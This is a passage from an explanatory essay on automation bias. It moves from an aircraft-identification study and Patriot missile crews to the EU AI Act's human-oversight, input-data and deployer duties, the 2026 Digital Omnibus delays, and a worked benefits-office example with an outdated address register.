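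The cadets' skill at the task may be the most important difference. People who can tell the aircraft apart have a reason to reject wrong advice, whatever they think of AI. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for this, because five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for group membership. If training did help the cadets, it may have done so by making them better at identifying aircraft or more careful in general.

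Skitka's simulator experiments also support specific training, since only lessons about automation errors reduced the number of false instructions that students followed. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognizing false alarms. Practicing with false alarms teaches a crew what they look like, but it cannot provide a missing IFF reply or a view of the wider airspace.

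### From a survey to a missile battery

Survey participants were under some time pressure, with only seconds to identify each aircraft, but they were in no danger and their mistakes had no consequences. A Patriot crew may die if it wrongly holds its fire, which gives it a reason to fire that the participants didn't have. Danger might also make people check more carefully, so its overall effect on automation bias is uncertain.

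Other differences suggest that the survey underestimates how often crews would follow a wrong classification. Participants identified each aircraft before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification from the start. People who judge first tend to rely on an aid less. The survey's aids were also wrong about half the time. A real system may be right for months, which makes people less watchful.

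The largest difference is that the researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it correctly. This made that part of the work a planted-error study. They left out the harder rounds, in which a feature might be completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice, although those rounds were more like the situation of the crew that shot down the Tornado. The cadets' low error rate therefore shows that they could reject wrong advice when the right answer was visible, but not how they would respond to a silent transponder with a minute to decide.

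A more useful experiment would randomly assign officers to different kinds of training and put them in a simulator with an aid that is nearly always right. It would then give the aid faulty input, leaving the crew another source to check in only some trials. When there is another source, researchers could measure whether training improves checking. They could also see whether crews without one hold fire, ask for help or accept the computer's answer, a choice that depends as much on the Army's rules as on the crew's trust in the machine.

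## European Union rules on input data and over-reliance

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for both the data that go into a decision aid and the people who rely on its output. Civilian organizations in the EU will therefore have less freedom than armed forces, which make their own rules about what a crew should do when a transponder is silent. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the law names, and they know of no earlier EU law that mentions a cognitive bias.

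The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. If a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The duties below apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

### What providers and deployers must do

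The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes the official text online. *Article 14* requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
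- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 15 also requires providers to make a system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. The article sets no threshold for resilience, which providers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. They must also prevent biased outputs from distorting later input, but only in systems that keep learning after release. This rule would not cover a fixed model that drafts medical notes for other models to read.

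Under *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

The same article requires the deployer to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data." The paragraph does not explicitly require the data to be accurate or up to date.

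Facial recognition has extra rules. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must verify it separately, though EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. The two checks may not provide independent evidence, since both people may be looking at the same blurred photograph. Police also may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on a search of recorded images. Unlike Detroit's settlement, the article does not specify what further evidence they need, so a photo line-up might be enough.

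### Which uses the Act covers

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a law firm's briefing, lists the high-risk uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Civil aviation has its own safety law, and the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under that law.

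Some systems in the listed areas are not classed as high-risk because their providers judge that they pose no significant risk, for example because they only support a person's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn such support into the real decision. However, a system in these areas that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026).

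The Act does not apply to systems when they are used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A European counterpart of the Patriot or Maven would therefore be exempt, as would an intelligence agency's use of a commercial chatbot. The same chatbot could fall under the Act if a benefits office used it to assess claims.

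### Later deadlines and unfinished guidance

The first amendments to the Act came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. The new dates are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

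| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as deciding on benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Other older system | Only once its design changes significantly |

"Older" refers to the model, not the individual copy, so a company could put one copy of a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and sell identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Few software makers leave a product unchanged for that long, so how long such a tool stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

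The Omnibus justifies the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards, which are supposed to set out how providers can comply. The Commission also missed a February deadline for guidelines and released a draft on May 19, 2026, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) write in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft explains only which systems are high-risk, not how to comply.

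The Commission also planned to produce guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers (European Office of Cyprus, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). The Omnibus now requires guidelines on Articles 14, 15 and 26, among others. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written its own guideline on Article 14, titled *Human oversight guideline*.

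### A benefits office with an outdated address file

Suppose a benefits office starts using a new AI system in 2028. The system uses a copy of the national population register to identify who lives at each address, adds up their incomes and estimates the chance that the office is overpaying. Anna's adult son moved out in January. In May, the office is still using a copy of the register from December, so the system counts his wages and recommends ending Anna's housing benefit. A caseworker approves the recommendation, although Anna stated on her latest form that she lives alone.

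The system is high-risk, because it helps decide who gets an essential service and it profiles people. Several duties may be relevant.

| What went wrong | Duty in question | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| The office used an old copy although a newer one was available | Relevant and sufficiently representative input (Article 26) | Benefits office |
| The software did not notice that the file and Anna's form disagreed | Resilience to errors and inconsistencies (Article 15) | Software provider |
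| The screen did not show the age of the file | Enabling overseers to understand limitations and detect anomalies (Article 14) | Software provider |
| The caseworker had no authority to reject the recommendation | Competent overseers with authority and support (Article 26) | Benefits office |
| The register itself still listed the son | None that clearly applies | Nobody, under the AI Act |

Even the first breach is open to dispute. Anna could argue that a record of who lived with her in December is not relevant to what she is owed in May. The office could reply that addresses are relevant to housing benefit and that the file covers every claimant, so the data meet the test even though some entries are wrong. Anna has the better argument if the Act is meant to protect people from bad decisions, but its wording does not settle the question. She could also argue that the file is not representative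 of all claimants, because an old file is much less accurate for people who move often than for people who don't.

The words "to the extent the deployer exercises control" cause more difficulty. The office controls how often it copies the register but not what the register contains. Suppose that 10% of claimants' households change each year, spread evenly, and that the register takes an average of three months to record a change. If the office makes a new copy once a year, the copy is six months old on average, and about 7.5% of the households in it are wrong. Two-thirds of those errors come from the office's delay in copying. With monthly copies, about 2.9% of the households are wrong, mostly because of the register's delay.

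In Anna's case, responsibility depends on when the register recorded the move. If that was in February, a fresh copy would have prevented the error, and the office had control. If it was in June, a fresh copy in May would have contained the same mistake. The body that runs the register is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system, so none of the duties in the table apply to it.

The Act also requires a provider to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies "services" or "components" for a high-risk system. It is unclear whether a data feed from a public register counts, particularly if the office connected it. Even if it does, the agreement covers the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, so it would not necessarily require anyone to correct an address.

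Anna has some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the AI Act leaves in force. The GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it applies to both the office and the register. But Anna or her lawyer would have to work out which organization caused the error, and the decision letter may not mention the register.

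### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not directly require providers to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may do little more than add a notice to the instructions. They argue that the Act should require more, because it calls for effective oversight and an untested measure may not work.

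They leave open whether awareness is enough. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that warnings and training about errors help somewhat. The Omnibus has weakened a more general duty. Organizations that use AI must now "support" their staff's understanding of it, but need not guarantee any particular level.

Awareness of automation bias is also of limited use when the input is wrong. A caseworker who worries about the bias may check the live register and find that the office's copy is out of date. If the register is wrong too, only Anna's form or a call to her would reveal the error. The caseworker therefore needs time and access to other evidence more than a reminder about automation bias.

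Laux and Ruschemeier also find a mismatch between what causes automation bias and whom the Act holds responsible for it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload and working conditions, but only the provider's duties mention the bias by name. They think it plausible to read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty, since overseers can hardly be competent if they don't know about the bias.

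A breach would be hard to prove because one bad decision rarely shows that someone was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for instance by looking at time stamps. If a caseworker had approved 300 recommendations at about eight seconds each, an expert could reasonably conclude from the logs that she had not checked them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also describes setting clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

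Sometimes people also disagree about what the right answer is. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider counts a result as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the ratio is 75%, but an employer might still consider the process fair. Anna's case is easier because where her son lived is a matter of fact.

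The Act mentions only over-reliance, which could push providers to design systems that encourage people to reject the output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in charge. In a benefits office, claimants would bear some of the harm, because a caseworker who overrides correct recommendations may refuse money to people who are entitled to it.

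### Can oversight rules protect a bad system?

Ben Green made a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight such policies expect. The policies then legitimize faulty tools, because they give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid blame. Anna's benefits office, for example, could defend its software by pointing out that a caseworker had approved every decision.

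*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarizes Green's alternative, institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. The AI Act partly meets this standard by requiring public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but they do not need the public's approval.

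The best reply to Green is that a legal duty gives people grounds to challenge a bad system. They can use logs to find patterns that no caseworker could see in a single file. The Act also requires that overseers have the authority to reject an output, so an office that punishes them for doing so is breaking the law. A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a substantial fine. Without the Act, an office could still have a caseworker sign every decision, but outsiders would be less likely to find out whether the signature reflected a real review.

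A signature may not protect the office in court either. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether an automated result had been decisive, even though a person had formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR, which restricts such decisions, even if everyone has followed the AI Act's oversight rules. If caseworkers approve nearly every recommendation, Anna could argue that the decision in her case was automated.

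This reply is convincing only if the records are good enough. Article 26 requires the office to keep the system's logs but does not require them to include the date of the address file. Without that date, Anna may be unable to show whether the office or the register was at fault. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a benefits dispute, because a claimant may not learn why her payments stopped until she has appealed.
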